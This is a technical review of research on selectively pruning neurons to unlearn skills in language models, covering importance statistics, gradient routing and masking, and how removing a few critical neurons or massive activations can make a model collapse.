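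The measure of success also favours removing code over removing general text. OPT-1.3B starts out about 19 percentage points more accurate on code than on the Pile, so pruning that reduced both accuracies to zero would produce a 19-point larger drop on code without being selective. For Galactica-1.3B, the difference is about 26 points. When general text is the forget set, the same pruning gives a gap of −19 or −26 points. Because Pochinkov and Schoots prune until no neurons remain, the largest gap for removing code can include much of this initial difference in accuracy.

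This makes some results look more selective than they are. The largest gap from pruning OPT's attention neurons was 28.4 points, only about 9 more than erasing both abilities would produce. The largest gap from pruning feed-forward neurons was 59.6 points, so that pruning was clearly selective. Dividing each accuracy by its starting value before calculating the gap would remove the bias and make the statistics easier to compare.

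The reversed comparison also uses a different measure of accuracy, the top-ten version that skips common tokens. This difference could partly explain why the order of the statistics changes. A researcher would need to score both directions with the same measure to find out whether it does.

### Adding several statistics together

One response to this uncertainty is to combine the statistics. *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* presents MANU, which adds abs, frequency, variance and rms terms for each dataset, then divides the forget-set total by the retain-set total plus ε. *PPU-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of unlearning in models that process images and text, still uses MANU as a baseline.

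MANU redefines the statistics to compare inputs that combine images and text with inputs that contain only text. Its abs term is

I_abs = |Z_multi − Z_text| / (Z_multi + Z_text + ε)

where Z_multi and Z_text are the neuron's mean absolute activations on the two kinds of input. The frequency and rms terms are similar contrasts. This creates a new way to miss a relevant neuron. Suppose a neuron averages 3 with images and 1 without them on the forget set, and 0.3 and 0.1 on the retain set. It is ten times as active on the forget set, but its abs term is 0.5 on both datasets. If all its activations shrink by the same factor of ten, its frequency term may change, because that term counts activations above a fixed threshold, but its rms term will not.

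The variance term reflects the overall size of the activations, but it has no upper limit, whereas the other three terms cannot exceed 1. It can therefore dominate the sum for neurons with large activations and add almost nothing for neurons with small ones. MANU's main results come from using all four terms together, so they cannot be used to tell which terms help.

### Comparisons from efficiency pruning

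*Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (Muralidharan, Sreenivas and colleagues, 2024) gives a more detailed comparison of criteria for making models smaller, although it uses only one dataset for ranking. The researchers pruned NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 15B to the dimensions of an 8-billion-parameter model. They recorded activations on 1,024 samples and summarised them first over the tokens of each text, then over the texts, trying the mean absolute value, the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares) and the variance at each step.

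The table gives the loss before any retraining for five of the nine combinations. Lower is better.

| Over tokens | Over texts | Loss on NVIDIA's data | Loss on WikiText2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | L2 norm | 7.18 | 7.23 |
| Mean | Mean | 7.21 | 6.89 |
| Variance | Mean | 7.94 | 8.29 |
| L2 norm | L2 norm | 8.73 | 8.37 |
| Variance | Variance | 10.55 | 11.14 |

For a single neuron, taking the mean twice gives abs, and taking the L2 norm twice gives a number proportional to rms. Abs did better than rms on both test sets, and the average variance within texts fell between them. Across the nine combinations, the mean was the best way to summarise tokens, whichever method came next.

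Rms did badly here, even though by the earlier identity it matches the squared disturbance from setting a neuron to zero. This result also differs from Sun and colleagues' finding that the L2 norm tended to work better than the sum of absolute values in Wanda. A few very large activations could explain the result, but the experiment does not isolate that cause. Muralidharan and colleagues pruned attention heads and coordinates of the tokens' vectors along with feed-forward neurons, so we can't tell from the table which component caused the differences. Their formula for feed-forward neurons also uses the value before the activation function, where Berisha and colleagues found variance to be a much worse guide.

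All the models in the table were badly damaged, since even a loss of 6.89 corresponds to a perplexity of about 980. To check whether the ranking would last, Muralidharan and colleagues retrained two of the pruned models on about 1.8 billion tokens. The model that used the mean over tokens and the L2 norm over texts stayed ahead of the one that used the L2 norm for both. They did not report this check for variance.

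*Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026), which compresses a Polish language model, builds on this approach and describes components with consistently low activations as the first candidates for removal. This ranking finds neurons that matter little on the sample as a whole. A statistic could do this well but compare two datasets poorly. When neurons are ranked by a ratio between the datasets, a small error in a weakly activating neuron's retain-set value may move it to the top of the list, although an error that affects every neuron's absolute size may cancel out.

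## When pruning removes one skill and spares the others

Ranking neurons helps remove a skill only if the network can lose the highest-scoring neurons and keep its other abilities. Pochinkov and Schoots's 2024 experiments achieved this most clearly with coding in OPT-6.7B, the largest OPT model they tested. Deleting feed-forward neurons lowered accuracy on code by about 35 per cent when accuracy on general text had fallen by 5 per cent, and by about 80 per cent when accuracy on general text had fallen by 20 per cent.

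These figures are shares of the starting accuracy. A model that began at 70 per cent on code and 51 per cent on the Pile, as OPT-1.3B does, would fall to about 46 per cent on code and 48 per cent on the Pile at the gentler stopping point, so it would still predict code almost as well as ordinary text. At the harsher stopping point, it would fall to 14 per cent on code and 41 per cent on the Pile. Pruning also becomes less selective as it continues. Measured as shares of starting accuracy, the first 35 points lost on code come with a loss of 5 points on general text, or seven to one, while the next 45 come with a further loss of 15, or three to one.

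The trade-off is similar when measured by perplexity. In the same model, pruning that raised perplexity on code 64-fold also doubled it on the Pile. That doubling is substantial, since perplexity rose by only about 40 per cent when FLAP deleted 30 per cent of LLaMA-7B for efficiency.

### Python and birds

In Pochinkov's early experiments, Python was much harder to separate from code in general than code was from general text. In the larger OPT and Galactica models, the separability percentage was about 65 to 75 for code and general text, compared with 20 to 35 for Python and code. In the smaller models, it was 45 to 65 for code and general text and 0 to 20 for Python and code, and deleting the supposed Python neurons had almost the same effect as deleting neurons at random.

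Some of this difficulty may arise because the general code dataset includes Python. Pochinkov and Schoots describe filtering code out of the Pile and birds out of ImageNet, but they don't mention filtering Python out of the code dataset. If a tenth of the retain set were Python, a neuron active only on Python would score at most 10, and losing Python completely would by itself lower accuracy on the retain set by about a tenth.

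The figures also suggest that skills are easier to separate in larger models. The comparison is fairly clean because models in the same family share a design and training data. The reason may be that a neuron in a larger network is less likely to represent several features. But the largest of these models had fewer than 7 billion parameters, so the trend may not continue at the size of current systems.

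Pruning removed bird recognition while largely sparing recognition of the other ImageNet classes. An image classifier is an easier case than a language model because it chooses from a fixed list of labels, whereas code has no such small set of outputs. If pruning lowers the scores for the bird labels enough, the classifier can fail on every bird even if its earlier layers still detect beaks and feathers.

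### Toxic comments and single image classes

To remove toxicity, Pochinkov and Schoots used Civil Comments, a collection of online comments with toxicity ratings from 0 to 1. Comments rated 0.8 or above formed the forget set, and those rated 0.2 or below formed the retain set. They deleted attention neurons from GPT-2 Large, 0.5 per cent at a time, and stopped at 6.5 per cent, when perplexity on Wikipedia text had risen by 0.5. They had the pruned model continue one provocative prompt 1,000 times and rated the results with an automatic classifier.

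| Model | Toxic outputs | Mean toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 3.5% → 0.3% | 0.08 → 0.02 | 18.0 → 18.5 |
| OPT-1.3B | 1.5% → 0.1% | 0.03 → 0.01 | 16.7 → 17.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1.5% → 0.0% | 0.06 → 0.03 | 7.90 → 7.94 |

Pruning cut the number of toxic comments from GPT-2 Large from 35 to three. An earlier method fine-tunes a copy of the model to be toxic, then subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original. In published results, it cut GPT-2 Large's toxic outputs from 4.8 to 0.8 per cent for the same rise in perplexity. Pruning thus removed 91 per cent of the toxic outputs and the earlier method 83 per cent, but the comparison is only approximate because Pochinkov and Schoots got different starting values from the earlier study.

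In Llama 2, deleting 0.5 per cent of both kinds of neuron was enough to make toxic text rarer. The model's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell only from 33.6 to 33.0 per cent, but guessing gives about 25 per cent, so even severe damage might have lowered the score by only about 9 points. Toxicity was also measured after only one prompt for each model, and the models may still have been able to write toxic text on request. When Pochinkov and Schoots pruned OPT much further, its mean toxicity sometimes rose again.

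They also removed single classes from an image classifier trained on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. The table gives percentage accuracy on the remaining classes and on the removed one. The "attack" columns give the percentage of removed-class images that a statistical attack identifies as training data. The ideal value is that of a model retrained without the class.

| Method | Rocket: others | Rocket: removed | Rocket: attack | Mushroom: others | Mushroom: removed | Mushroom: attack |
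|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 89.8 | 93.9 | 98.6 | 89.8 | 94.7 | 92.8 |
| Retraining without the class | 90.1 | 0.0 | 3.2 | 90.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| Selective pruning | 89.4 | 0.0 | 3.8 | 89.5 | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Selective synaptic dampening | 88.9 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 88.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Fine-tuning on the other classes | 85.5 | 60.1 | 1.2 | 85.3 | 70.8 | 0.8 |

Selective pruning preserved the other classes better than any of the five listed alternatives to full retraining, including three not shown here. Selective synaptic dampening, which shrinks weights instead of deleting neurons, did nearly as well and removed the mushroom class completely. This is good evidence that pruning can compete with other methods on a small target. But a single class is even easier to remove than all birds, since the network only has to stop outputting one label.

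### How removing one kind of text affects the rest

If separation depends on how different two datasets are, removing a model's ability on one kind of text should do the most damage to its ability on the most similar kinds. *Modularity in Transformers* provides data to test this in Mistral 7B. For each of 19 kinds of text, it deleted feed-forward neurons until accuracy on that text had fallen by about 20 per cent, then measured accuracy on all the others. The retain set was the Pile. The table shows some of the results as percentages of the original accuracy.

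| Text removed | Code | StackExchange | Biology | PubMed Central | EuroParl | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 78 | 86 | 99 | 94 | 99 | 98 |
| StackExchange | 76 | 77 | 98 | 93 | 97 | 96 |
| Biology | 100 | 99 | 78 | 97 | 97 | 98 |
| PubMed Central | 96 | 95 | 92 | 79 | 96 | 96 |
| PhilPapers | 97 | 98 | 94 | 96 | 44 | 94 |

Removing biology left code intact, while removing code damaged performance on StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites with many programming questions, more than on the other text in the table. Removing code lowered accuracy on StackExchange by 14 per cent, but removing StackExchange lowered accuracy on code by 24 per cent, slightly more than on StackExchange itself. So one skill may be easy to remove without harming another, even when the second is hard to remove without harming the first.

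Pruning to remove PhilPapers, a collection of philosophy papers, clearly failed to spare EuroParl, the proceedings of the European Parliament. It cut accuracy on EuroParl to 44 per cent of the original, while pruning to remove EuroParl itself cut it only to 78 per cent. EuroParl contains many languages, so the deleted neurons may have served languages other than English, though the paper does not test this. Using the Pile as the retain set did not prevent this loss, even though the Pile includes EuroParl. An average over such a varied set can hide a large loss on one part of it.

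Pochinkov and Schoots leave open whether pruning removes knowledge of a subject or only the ability to handle text in a particular format, but the same experiments offer some evidence. Pruning Mistral to remove its ability on PubMed Central, a collection of biomedical papers, cut its score on MMLU's professional medicine questions to 65 per cent of the original. Pruning to remove its ability on biology text cut its college biology score to 75 per cent. Multiple-choice questions have a very different format from research papers, so the deleted neurons were probably used for medical and biological content.

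Some smaller changes in the MMLU scores are probably noise. The abstract algebra score rose to 118 per cent of its original value after code was removed. If the starting score was 28 correct answers, which fits the published percentages for that subject, the gain is only five questions.

The paper also pruned a vision transformer, using CIFAR-100's 20 broad categories. Removing insects also reduced accuracy on other invertebrates, and accuracy on fish, aquatic mammals and reptiles tended to fall together. Pruning was much less selective when the aim was an 80 per cent loss of accuracy on the chosen category instead of 50 per cent. The proposed explanation is that the unpruned attention layers still carried a strong signal about that category, so further deletions in the feed-forward layers affected it less and everything else more.

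### Shared neurons and untrained networks

On average, the selection for one kind of text contained 3.4 per cent of Mistral's feed-forward neurons. Two random selections of that size would share about 3.4 per cent of their neurons. *Modularity in Transformers* found larger overlaps between the selections for related kinds of text, such as abstracts and full papers from PubMed, or technical chat and posts on the forum Hacker News. In the vision transformer, the average selection was 12.5 per cent.

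A similar pattern of overlaps also appeared in randomly initialised copies of both models, which have learned no skills. Training lowered most of the overlaps in Mistral but preserved or increased those between closely related texts. In the vision transformer, the two vehicle categories overlapped little before training and much more after it.

The paper interprets the resemblance as support for a weak version of the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that training builds on useful parts a network happens to contain at the start. A simpler explanation is that similar inputs tend to produce similar activations in any network. Code has more brackets and indentation than prose, and even a network with random weights will respond differently to those tokens. A high score therefore does not prove that a neuron contributes to a skill. The comparison used only one random copy of each model.

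Another result suggests that training does organise neurons by subject. When the paper grouped each layer's neurons by the similarity of their input weights, the neurons selected for one subject were concentrated in fewer groups in the trained models than in the random ones. This effect was strongest in the early layers of the vision transformer and in the early and late layers of Mistral.

### Feed-forward neurons, attention neurons and dropout

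Pochinkov and Schoots compared the two kinds of neuron by the largest gap, in percentage points, between the accuracy drop on code and the drop on general text. Three of their four models were trained with dropout, which randomly sets some activations to zero at each training step.

| Model | Dropout | Feed-forward neurons | Attention neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | Yes | 59.6 | 28.4 |
| Galactica-1.3B | Yes | 52.4 | 41.7 |
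| RoBERTa-355M | Yes | 58.3 | 41.5 |
| Pythia-1.4B | No | 46.2 | 46.6 |

Feed-forward pruning was more selective than attention pruning in every model except Pythia, where the two were equally selective. Code's higher starting accuracy inflates the gaps in both columns, so it does not explain the difference between them. When Pochinkov and Schoots also deleted 0.5 per cent of OPT's attention neurons in each round of feed-forward pruning, the results changed little beyond random variation.

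Attention neurons may be less specialised because they mostly move information between tokens, which any kind of text requires. But this probably depends on the skill. The toxicity experiment on GPT-2 Large succeeded with attention neurons alone, and disabling just five attention heads removed most of a model's mathematical ability.

Pochinkov and Schoots suggest that dropout makes neurons more specialised. They had expected the opposite, since disabling neurons at random during training could lead a network to store backups, which should make a skill harder to remove. In support, they cite a finding that dropout reduces superposition. This is plausible because dropping a neuron disturbs every feature that shares it, so training with dropout may favour less sharing.

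Other differences between the models explain the results less well. Pythia shares its GELU activation with Galactica and RoBERTa, and its use of biases with OPT and RoBERTa. Of the properties that Pochinkov and Schoots list, only the lack of dropout is unique to Pythia. Still, a single model without dropout is weak evidence. The models also differ in their training data, and Pythia was trained on the Pile, the source of the retain set. A proper test would be to train the same model with and without dropout, then prune both versions. Pochinkov and Schoots propose adding dropout to attention neurons during training but have not tried it.

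### Removing the core skill of a specialised model

A more recent paper, *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, studies Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math and Qwen2.5-Coder, each in versions with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. It scores feed-forward neurons by how much more active they are on the target task than on question answering and dialogue. It tests mathematics with about 1,300 school problems from GSM8K and coding with the 164 programming tasks of HumanEval.

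Deleting the neurons most selective for the task destroyed the models' ability to do it. All four models were close to failure after losing about 5 per cent of their feed-forward neurons. At about 10 per cent, their accuracy was near zero and they often produced meaningless text. Deleting the least selective neurons did much less harm. The table below shows the percentage of problems solved.

| Least selective neurons deleted | Math 7B | Math 1.5B | Coder 7B | Coder 1.5B |
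|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5 | 84.0 | 85.4 | 62.8 |
| 10% | 92.2 | 82.1 | 79.3 | 45.1 |
| 20% | 85.7 | 68.9 | 65.9 | 32.9 |
| 35% | 57.9 | 22.4 | 43.3 | 6.7 |

Deleting neurons at random had an effect between those of deleting the most selective and the least selective ones, so the ranking carries information about which neurons a task needs. But low-ranked neurons can still be useful for the task. Deleting the least selective 5 per cent lowered the smaller coding model's score by almost a quarter.

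Some of these deletions also damaged the more basic ability to end a response. With 30 per cent of its least selective neurons removed, the larger mathematics model still solved 68.7 per cent of the problems, but almost every response ended up repeating endlessly, often after the model had already given the right answer.

The pruned models also answered 200 question-answering prompts and 200 dialogue prompts, to test whether other abilities survived. Automatic measures scored how similar each answer was in meaning to the intact model's. Answers stayed fairly similar after the task-selective neurons were deleted and changed most after the least selective ones were. Deleting neurons from the two ends of the ranking thus had opposite effects, which would be hard to explain if mathematics and coding were simply more fragile than conversation.

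The similarity measure is coarse, however. "The treaty was signed in 1919" and "The treaty was signed in 1991" would count as very similar, although one of them is wrong. A short conversational answer can also still be acceptable with errors that would make a mathematical solution or a program fail. Long answers on non-mathematical subjects would have made a fairer comparison.

Each result comes from a single run, except for random pruning, which was repeated with two seeds. With 164 coding tasks, a score near 50 per cent has a standard error of about four percentage points. This matters little for a collapse to zero but makes small differences in the table unreliable.

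The paper also tested skills that are easy to separate. It left code out of the comparison for the mathematics models, and mathematics out of the comparison for the coding models, because the two skills may share structure. The results therefore don't show whether the mathematics models could still program after losing their mathematics neurons. Testing this would be closer to separating Python from other code. Specialised training may also have concentrated the skill in fewer neurons than in a general model, although *Math Neurosurgery* reports isolating mathematical reasoning in general models too.

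### Evidence that skills are spread out

Not every study finds such concentration. Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, studied three models from the Llama family. They used pruning to estimate how much each module, a unit much larger than a neuron, matters for a range of multiple-choice datasets. They linked each dataset to the skills it requires, then grouped modules that serve similar mixtures of skills.

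Each group of modules had its own mixture of skills, and the differences were statistically significant. But when Bhandari and colleagues grouped the skills by the modules each relies on, the groups did not match categories from psychology such as memory, language and social cognition. They then fine-tuned only the modules linked to a set of skills, using datasets for those skills. This changed the weights more than fine-tuning a random set of the same size, but gave no clear advantage in accuracy. Fine-tuning the whole model worked best.

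This is only weak evidence against removing specific skills by pruning neurons. The experiment shows where a model can learn, and a module that never served a skill may still be able to learn it. Modules are also large enough that results for a whole module can miss specialised neurons, as averages over attention heads do. And a network may divide skills differently from human psychology. The study is stronger evidence against the idea that each broad ability has its own region of the network.

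### Skills without a dataset

Pochinkov and Schoots hope that their method will also remove harmful skills such as manipulation, but pruning can find only what distinguishes the forget set from the retain set. Suppose a researcher uses scam emails as the forget set and Wikipedia as the retain set. Neurons that respond to greetings, payment details and direct address would score high. After pruning these neurons, the model might write poor emails but manipulate people just as well in conversation.

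A retain set of honest emails about money would help, because features common to both sets would get a ratio near 1. But someone would have to collect and label both sets, and manipulation may be visible only over a long exchange in which each sentence is harmless on its own. Coding is unusually convenient because code files are easy to identify.

Accurate labels are hard to get even for well-defined subjects. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites a classifier for hazardous biology that catches 98 per cent of the relevant documents, but only 44 per cent of the documents it flags are relevant. More than half of a forget set built with it would be harmless text.

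### Training a network so that deletion works

Instead of searching a finished network for a skill, developers can decide during training where the skill will go. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, propose this partly because finding the exact part of a trained network that performs a task is so difficult. Their method controls which weights each training example can change. At a chosen neuron, it replaces the activation a with

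m · a + (1 − m) · stop(a)

where stop(a) has the same value as a but lets no gradient through, and m is a number chosen for each example. The sum always equals a, so the network's output is unaffected. But the gradient that reaches the neuron is m times its usual size. With m = 0, the example cannot change the neuron's input weights through that neuron.

To remove a skill, Cloud and colleagues add new neurons to some layers, steer what the model learns from selected forget-set tokens towards those neurons, and delete them after training. They then fine-tune the model briefly on the retain set to repair the damage. They tested this on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. The forget set was every story that mentioned forests, trees or woodland, a fifth of the total. When only some of those stories were labelled, the method worked better than the alternatives, including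 leaving the labelled stories out of the training data. They report that it also works in a model with 0.7 billion parameters.

The method can work with incomplete labels because of an effect called absorption. In a 303-million-parameter model, only the word "California" was routed to a single coordinate of the token's vector. After training, that coordinate was also associated with Oregon, Texas and Sacramento. Once part of the network starts to handle a subject, the network seems to use that part for related examples too, whether or not they are labeled. This reduces the need for complete labels, but it could also capture related knowledge that the developer wants to keep.

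Shilov and colleagues developed a stricter version, selective gradient masking. In every layer, they reserve a few feed-forward neurons and one of 32 attention heads for the forget set. Call their weights θ_forget and all the others θ_retain. The training program treats three kinds of text differently:

- On text labelled for forgetting, it updates only θ_forget.
- On text labelled for keeping, it sets θ_forget to zero, so the rest of the network learns to manage without those weights.
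- On unlabelled text, it trains the whole network as usual.

After training, the developer sets θ_forget to zero for good.

Shilov and colleagues first tested a 64-million-parameter model trained on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the skill to remove. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen only 965,000 Spanish tokens, so less than 1 per cent of the unlabelled Spanish had leaked into the rest of the network. Leakage stayed between 0.5 and 2 per cent with up to 40 per cent of the Spanish unlabelled, and fell as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters.

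In the second test, Shilov and colleagues removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. They had reserved 64 of the 4,096 feed-forward neurons in each layer (1.6 per cent) and one attention head for biology. For any given loss on other subjects, the loss on biology was higher than when they left biology articles out of the training data, and higher than when they also left out articles on medicine, chemistry and environmental science. This is probably because articles on other subjects contain some biology, which filtering whole articles cannot remove.

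Before measuring the loss, they also trained a correction to the overall probability of each token. Without it, the loss can rise sharply because deletion makes the model assign tiny probabilities to a subject's words, even if the model still ranks the best-fitting of those words highest. Pochinkov and Schoots made no such correction, so the large rise in OPT's perplexity on code may overstate how much knowledge it lost. Restoring the removed biology knowledge also took seven times as much further training as it did after a common unlearning method that edits a finished model.

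The method needed 5 to 6 per cent more computation to reach the same performance on other subjects. Developers must also choose the skill before training starts, so the method cannot help with existing models or dangers that emerge later. Shilov and colleagues describe their results as a proof of concept. They measured only loss, because their models were too small to get meaningful scores on tests of dangerous knowledge. Biology also made up almost 4 per cent of the training text, probably far more than a truly hazardous subject would.

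## Collapse, backup mechanisms and the return of removed skills

Importance scores describe neurons in a working network. Removing neurons can make the rest of the network behave in ways the scores did not predict. Pochinkov and Schoots saw the most severe case when removing toxicity from Llama 2 7B. Pruning 0.5 per cent of both kinds of neuron barely changed the model, but a second round of the same size could wreck it, with its MMLU score falling to zero and its perplexity rising above 100,000.

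Both figures are worse than random guessing would produce. Guessing on MMLU scores about 25 per cent, so a score of zero probably means that the model no longer answered in the expected format. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, and a model that gave each the same probability would have a perplexity of 32,000. The damaged model's perplexity was higher, so it gave high probability to wrong tokens. The share of outputs above the toxicity threshold stayed at zero throughout, so a researcher who tracked only that number would have recorded a success.

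Llama 2 7B has about 352,000 feed-forward neurons, and the two rounds removed roughly 3,500 of them. Pochinkov and Schoots saw no collapse when they pruned attention neurons alone, so they attribute the collapse to a few "critical" neurons in the feed-forward layers. They suspect that these neurons had very large activations and that deleting them disrupted layer normalisation. They did not test this explanation, but we can judge its plausibility from later research on large activations.

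### Massive activations and layer normalisation

In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found extreme values in Llama 2 7B, in two fixed coordinates (1415 and 2533) of the vectors that pass between its layers. They appear only on the starting token and on the first full stop or line break. Across the models studied, such values can be 100,000 times larger than others and hardly change with the input. Sun and colleagues call them indispensable bias terms, meaning that the network depends on them as constants.

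A network can carry such values because of where it normalises. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) writes the update made by layer ℓ of a typical model as

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + F_ℓ(Norm(h_(ℓ−1)))

where h is a token's vector and F_ℓ stands for the layer's attention and feed-forward blocks. The blocks receive only the normalised vector, so a large value costs little when the model makes a prediction. In Llama models the normalisation is

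Norm(h)_i = g_i · h_i / √((1/d) Σ_j h_j²)

where d is the number of coordinates and g_i is a learned constant.

Suppose a token's vector has 4,096 coordinates, as in Llama 2 7B, all of size 1 except for one of size 1,000. RMSNorm divides each coordinate by the root mean square of the vector, which is about 15.7 here. Ignoring the learned constants, the large coordinate becomes 63.9 and the others shrink to 0.064. If the large value is set to zero, the divisor falls to about 1 and the other 4,095 coordinates reach the next block about sixteen times larger than before, which changes nearly everything that later layers receive from that token.

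The damage may spread beyond one token. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), which studied mainly Llama and Qwen models, found that normalisation turns tokens with massive activations into sparse, nearly constant vectors. These vectors enable "attention sinks", tokens that attract a large share of the attention whatever the text is about. Every later token can attend to the sink, so removing the massive activation would shift that attention elsewhere and could disturb predictions throughout the text.

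Feed-forward neurons produce these values, which fits the observation that attention pruning was safe. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces them to the normalisation and feed-forward weights of a single layer, from which they travel on through the network. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, found that one coordinate of the vector entering the responsible feed-forward block controls whether they appear. The formula for gated neurons shows how. If that coordinate has a very large value t and dominates the vector, neuron k's two factors are about t·u_k and t·g_k, where u_k and g_k are its weights on the coordinate. SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and sends large negative ones to nearly zero. When t·g_k is positive, therefore,

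z_k ≈ t² · u_k · g_k

Doubling t quadruples the activation. Mao and colleagues show that the block's output then reduces to a mixture of a few columns of the output matrix, and that these columns already have the shape of a massive activation. Each column belongs to one feed-forward neuron, so deleting those few neurons should prevent the massive activation from forming.

This makes the suspicion credible for Llama 2, though nobody has confirmed it for the pruned model. A simple, direct check would be to run the model after each round of pruning and see whether the values in coordinates 1415 and 2533 vanish when the perplexity jumps.

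### How few neurons can cause a collapse

Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, searched for the smallest set of neurons whose removal ruins a model. They add random noise to the token vectors of a 30-token text and record how far each neuron's activation moves:

Imp(s) = (1/K) Σ_i |A_s(x) − A_s(x + α·ε_i)|

Here A_s is the activation of neuron s, x is the text's token vectors, and ε_i is one of K = 100 samples of standard normal noise, each multiplied by α = 5. The method then sets neurons to zero in order of this score until perplexity rises at least tenfold.

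Removing between 3 and 45 neurons was enough to cause collapse in 21 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. In Gemma-7B, removing three neurons raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 10 to 6 × 10²¹. The paper's abstract reports a rise of 20 orders of magnitude for a 72-billion-parameter model, but the detailed results show that model, Qwen2.5-72B, rising from 10.2 to 22,400. The paper also counts milder cases as collapse, such as Qwen2.5-32B, whose perplexity rose from 7.4 to 101 after it lost 45 neurons. Three models of about 70 billion parameters scored zero on all seven benchmarks, which included mathematics, coding and factual questions, so the damage was general rather than selective.

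Qin and colleagues found four critical neurons in each of two small Llama models. Most of the damage came from removing these neurons together. The table gives each model's perplexity after they removed different subsets of the four.

| Critical neurons removed | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 13.5 |
| Any one | 18.1–18.5 | 13.4–13.7 |
| Any two | 19.0–19.7 | 13.9–14.2 |
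| Any three | 22.7–24.9 | 15.4–30.2 |
| All four | 1,585,571 | 386,563 |

If the four separate effects on the loss were additive, the smaller model's perplexity would reach only about 19.6. Deleting neurons one at a time, which looks like the most reliable measure of importance, would therefore not have predicted the actual increase.

These critical neurons are probably coordinates of the block's output, where a massive activation would appear, rather than feed-forward neurons in the sense used so far. Qin and colleagues treat the outputs of a block's gate, input and output matrices as separate neurons, and most of the critical ones belong to the output matrix. Setting a gate or input value to zero does delete a feed-forward neuron, because the neuron's activation is the product of the two. This caused less damage, but still a lot for so few neurons. Removing the top ten raised perplexity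 from 17.9 to 73.6 in Llama-3.2-1B, which has about 131,000 feed-forward neurons, and from 13.5 to 16.5 in Llama-3.2-3B. Removing a thousand raised it to 307 and 498, respectively.

*Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025) reports the closest match to the Llama 2 collapse, in LLaVA-1.5-7b, which adds image input to a fine-tuned version of Llama 2 7B. Masking just five neurons at the gate matrix, or four at the output matrix, made the model collapse, while masking the same number of randomly chosen neurons had a negligible effect. It would therefore not be surprising if the 3,500 neurons that Pochinkov and Schoots deleted included a combination that causes collapse.

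Qin and colleagues deny that their neurons are merely outliers in scale, and one of their results counts against the suspicion about large activations. In three models of about 70 billion parameters, they removed up to 1,000 neurons in order of activation size, and perplexity rose only modestly. Ranking by gradient size also failed to find the neurons they had identified. They conclude that both measures fail to capture how sensitive a neuron is to changes in the input.

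The table suggests another explanation. A ranking that found three of the four critical neurons but missed the last would produce a perplexity of about 24 and appear to have failed. Averaging activations over a text can also lower a neuron's rank if its activation is extreme on one token and small on the rest. The paper's other evidence is that the collapse looks the same in 16-bit, 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic. This rules out rounding and overflow as the cause, but it doesn't show whether the neurons carry massive activations, because those are large at any precision.

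### Why a ratio gives no protection

A neuron that produces a massive activation does so on the starting token of every text, so its importance is high on both the forget set and the retain set, and the ratio between the two is close to 1. Because the ratio does not reflect absolute size, the neuron looks no more dangerous to delete than one that hardly matters on either set.

Small differences between the datasets can then push a neuron over the threshold. Suppose its activation is 500 on the first token of each text and 0.05 on all other tokens. If texts average 40 tokens in the forget set and 80 in the retain set, its mean absolute activation is about 12.5 on the forget set and 6.3 on the retain set. The ratio is about 2 only because the forget-set texts are shorter. Online comments vary a lot in length, so this could have happened in the toxicity experiment, although Pochinkov and Schoots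 do not report the lengths or say which neurons were responsible. Leaving the first token out of the statistics would remove this error, but it would also hide the neuron's main function.

The largest absolute activation is a fragile basis for ranking neurons, but a researcher could use it more safely as a veto, exempting any neuron with an extreme value on the retain set. The results of Qin and colleagues suggest this rule might still miss some critical neurons, so it makes sense to measure retain-set perplexity after every cut as well. If cutting 1,761 feed-forward neurons (0.5 per cent of those in Llama 2 7B) causes a collapse, the researcher can restore them in order and search for the point at which the model recovers, which takes about 11 tests if each one halves the list. In the two small Llama models, restoring any one of the four critical neurons would have averted the collapse.

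### Other components take over

Networks can also lose less capability than expected after a deletion, because backup mechanisms take over. McGrath and colleagues named this self-repair in language models the "hydra effect" in 2023, and Pochinkov and Schoots cite it.

Suppose component A adds 4 to the score of the correct next token and component B adds 1. Deleting A would lower the score by 4 if B stayed the same. If B's contribution instead rises to 4, the score falls by only 1, so B has offset three-quarters of the loss.

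Normalisation can produce a weaker form of repair without any component changing its output. For example, suppose a vector has a part of length 8 that points towards the correct answer and a perpendicular part of length 6. Its total length is 10, so rescaling it to length 1 makes the answer part 0.8. If deletion removes 6 of the 8, the total length falls to 6.3 and the answer part becomes 0.32 after rescaling. Dividing by the original length of 10 would have given 0.2, so the shorter length recovers about a fifth of the loss.

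Self-repair differs from ordinary redundancy, in which several components together already supply more than enough. Qin and colleagues suggest that when one critical neuron is missing, the remaining ones partly compensate. Their perplexity figures cannot show whether those neurons changed their activations or were already sufficient. Redundant neurons that are active on the forget set can score highly from the start, so a single round of pruning can remove them all, but it will miss a backup that becomes active only after a deletion.

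Remeasuring between rounds finds a backup only if the backup becomes active on the forget set in the damaged model and stands out from the neurons that serve the retain set. If the backup is a general-purpose component that had spare capacity, its ratio may stay near 1, and the skill will then partly survive.

### Performance that rises with further pruning

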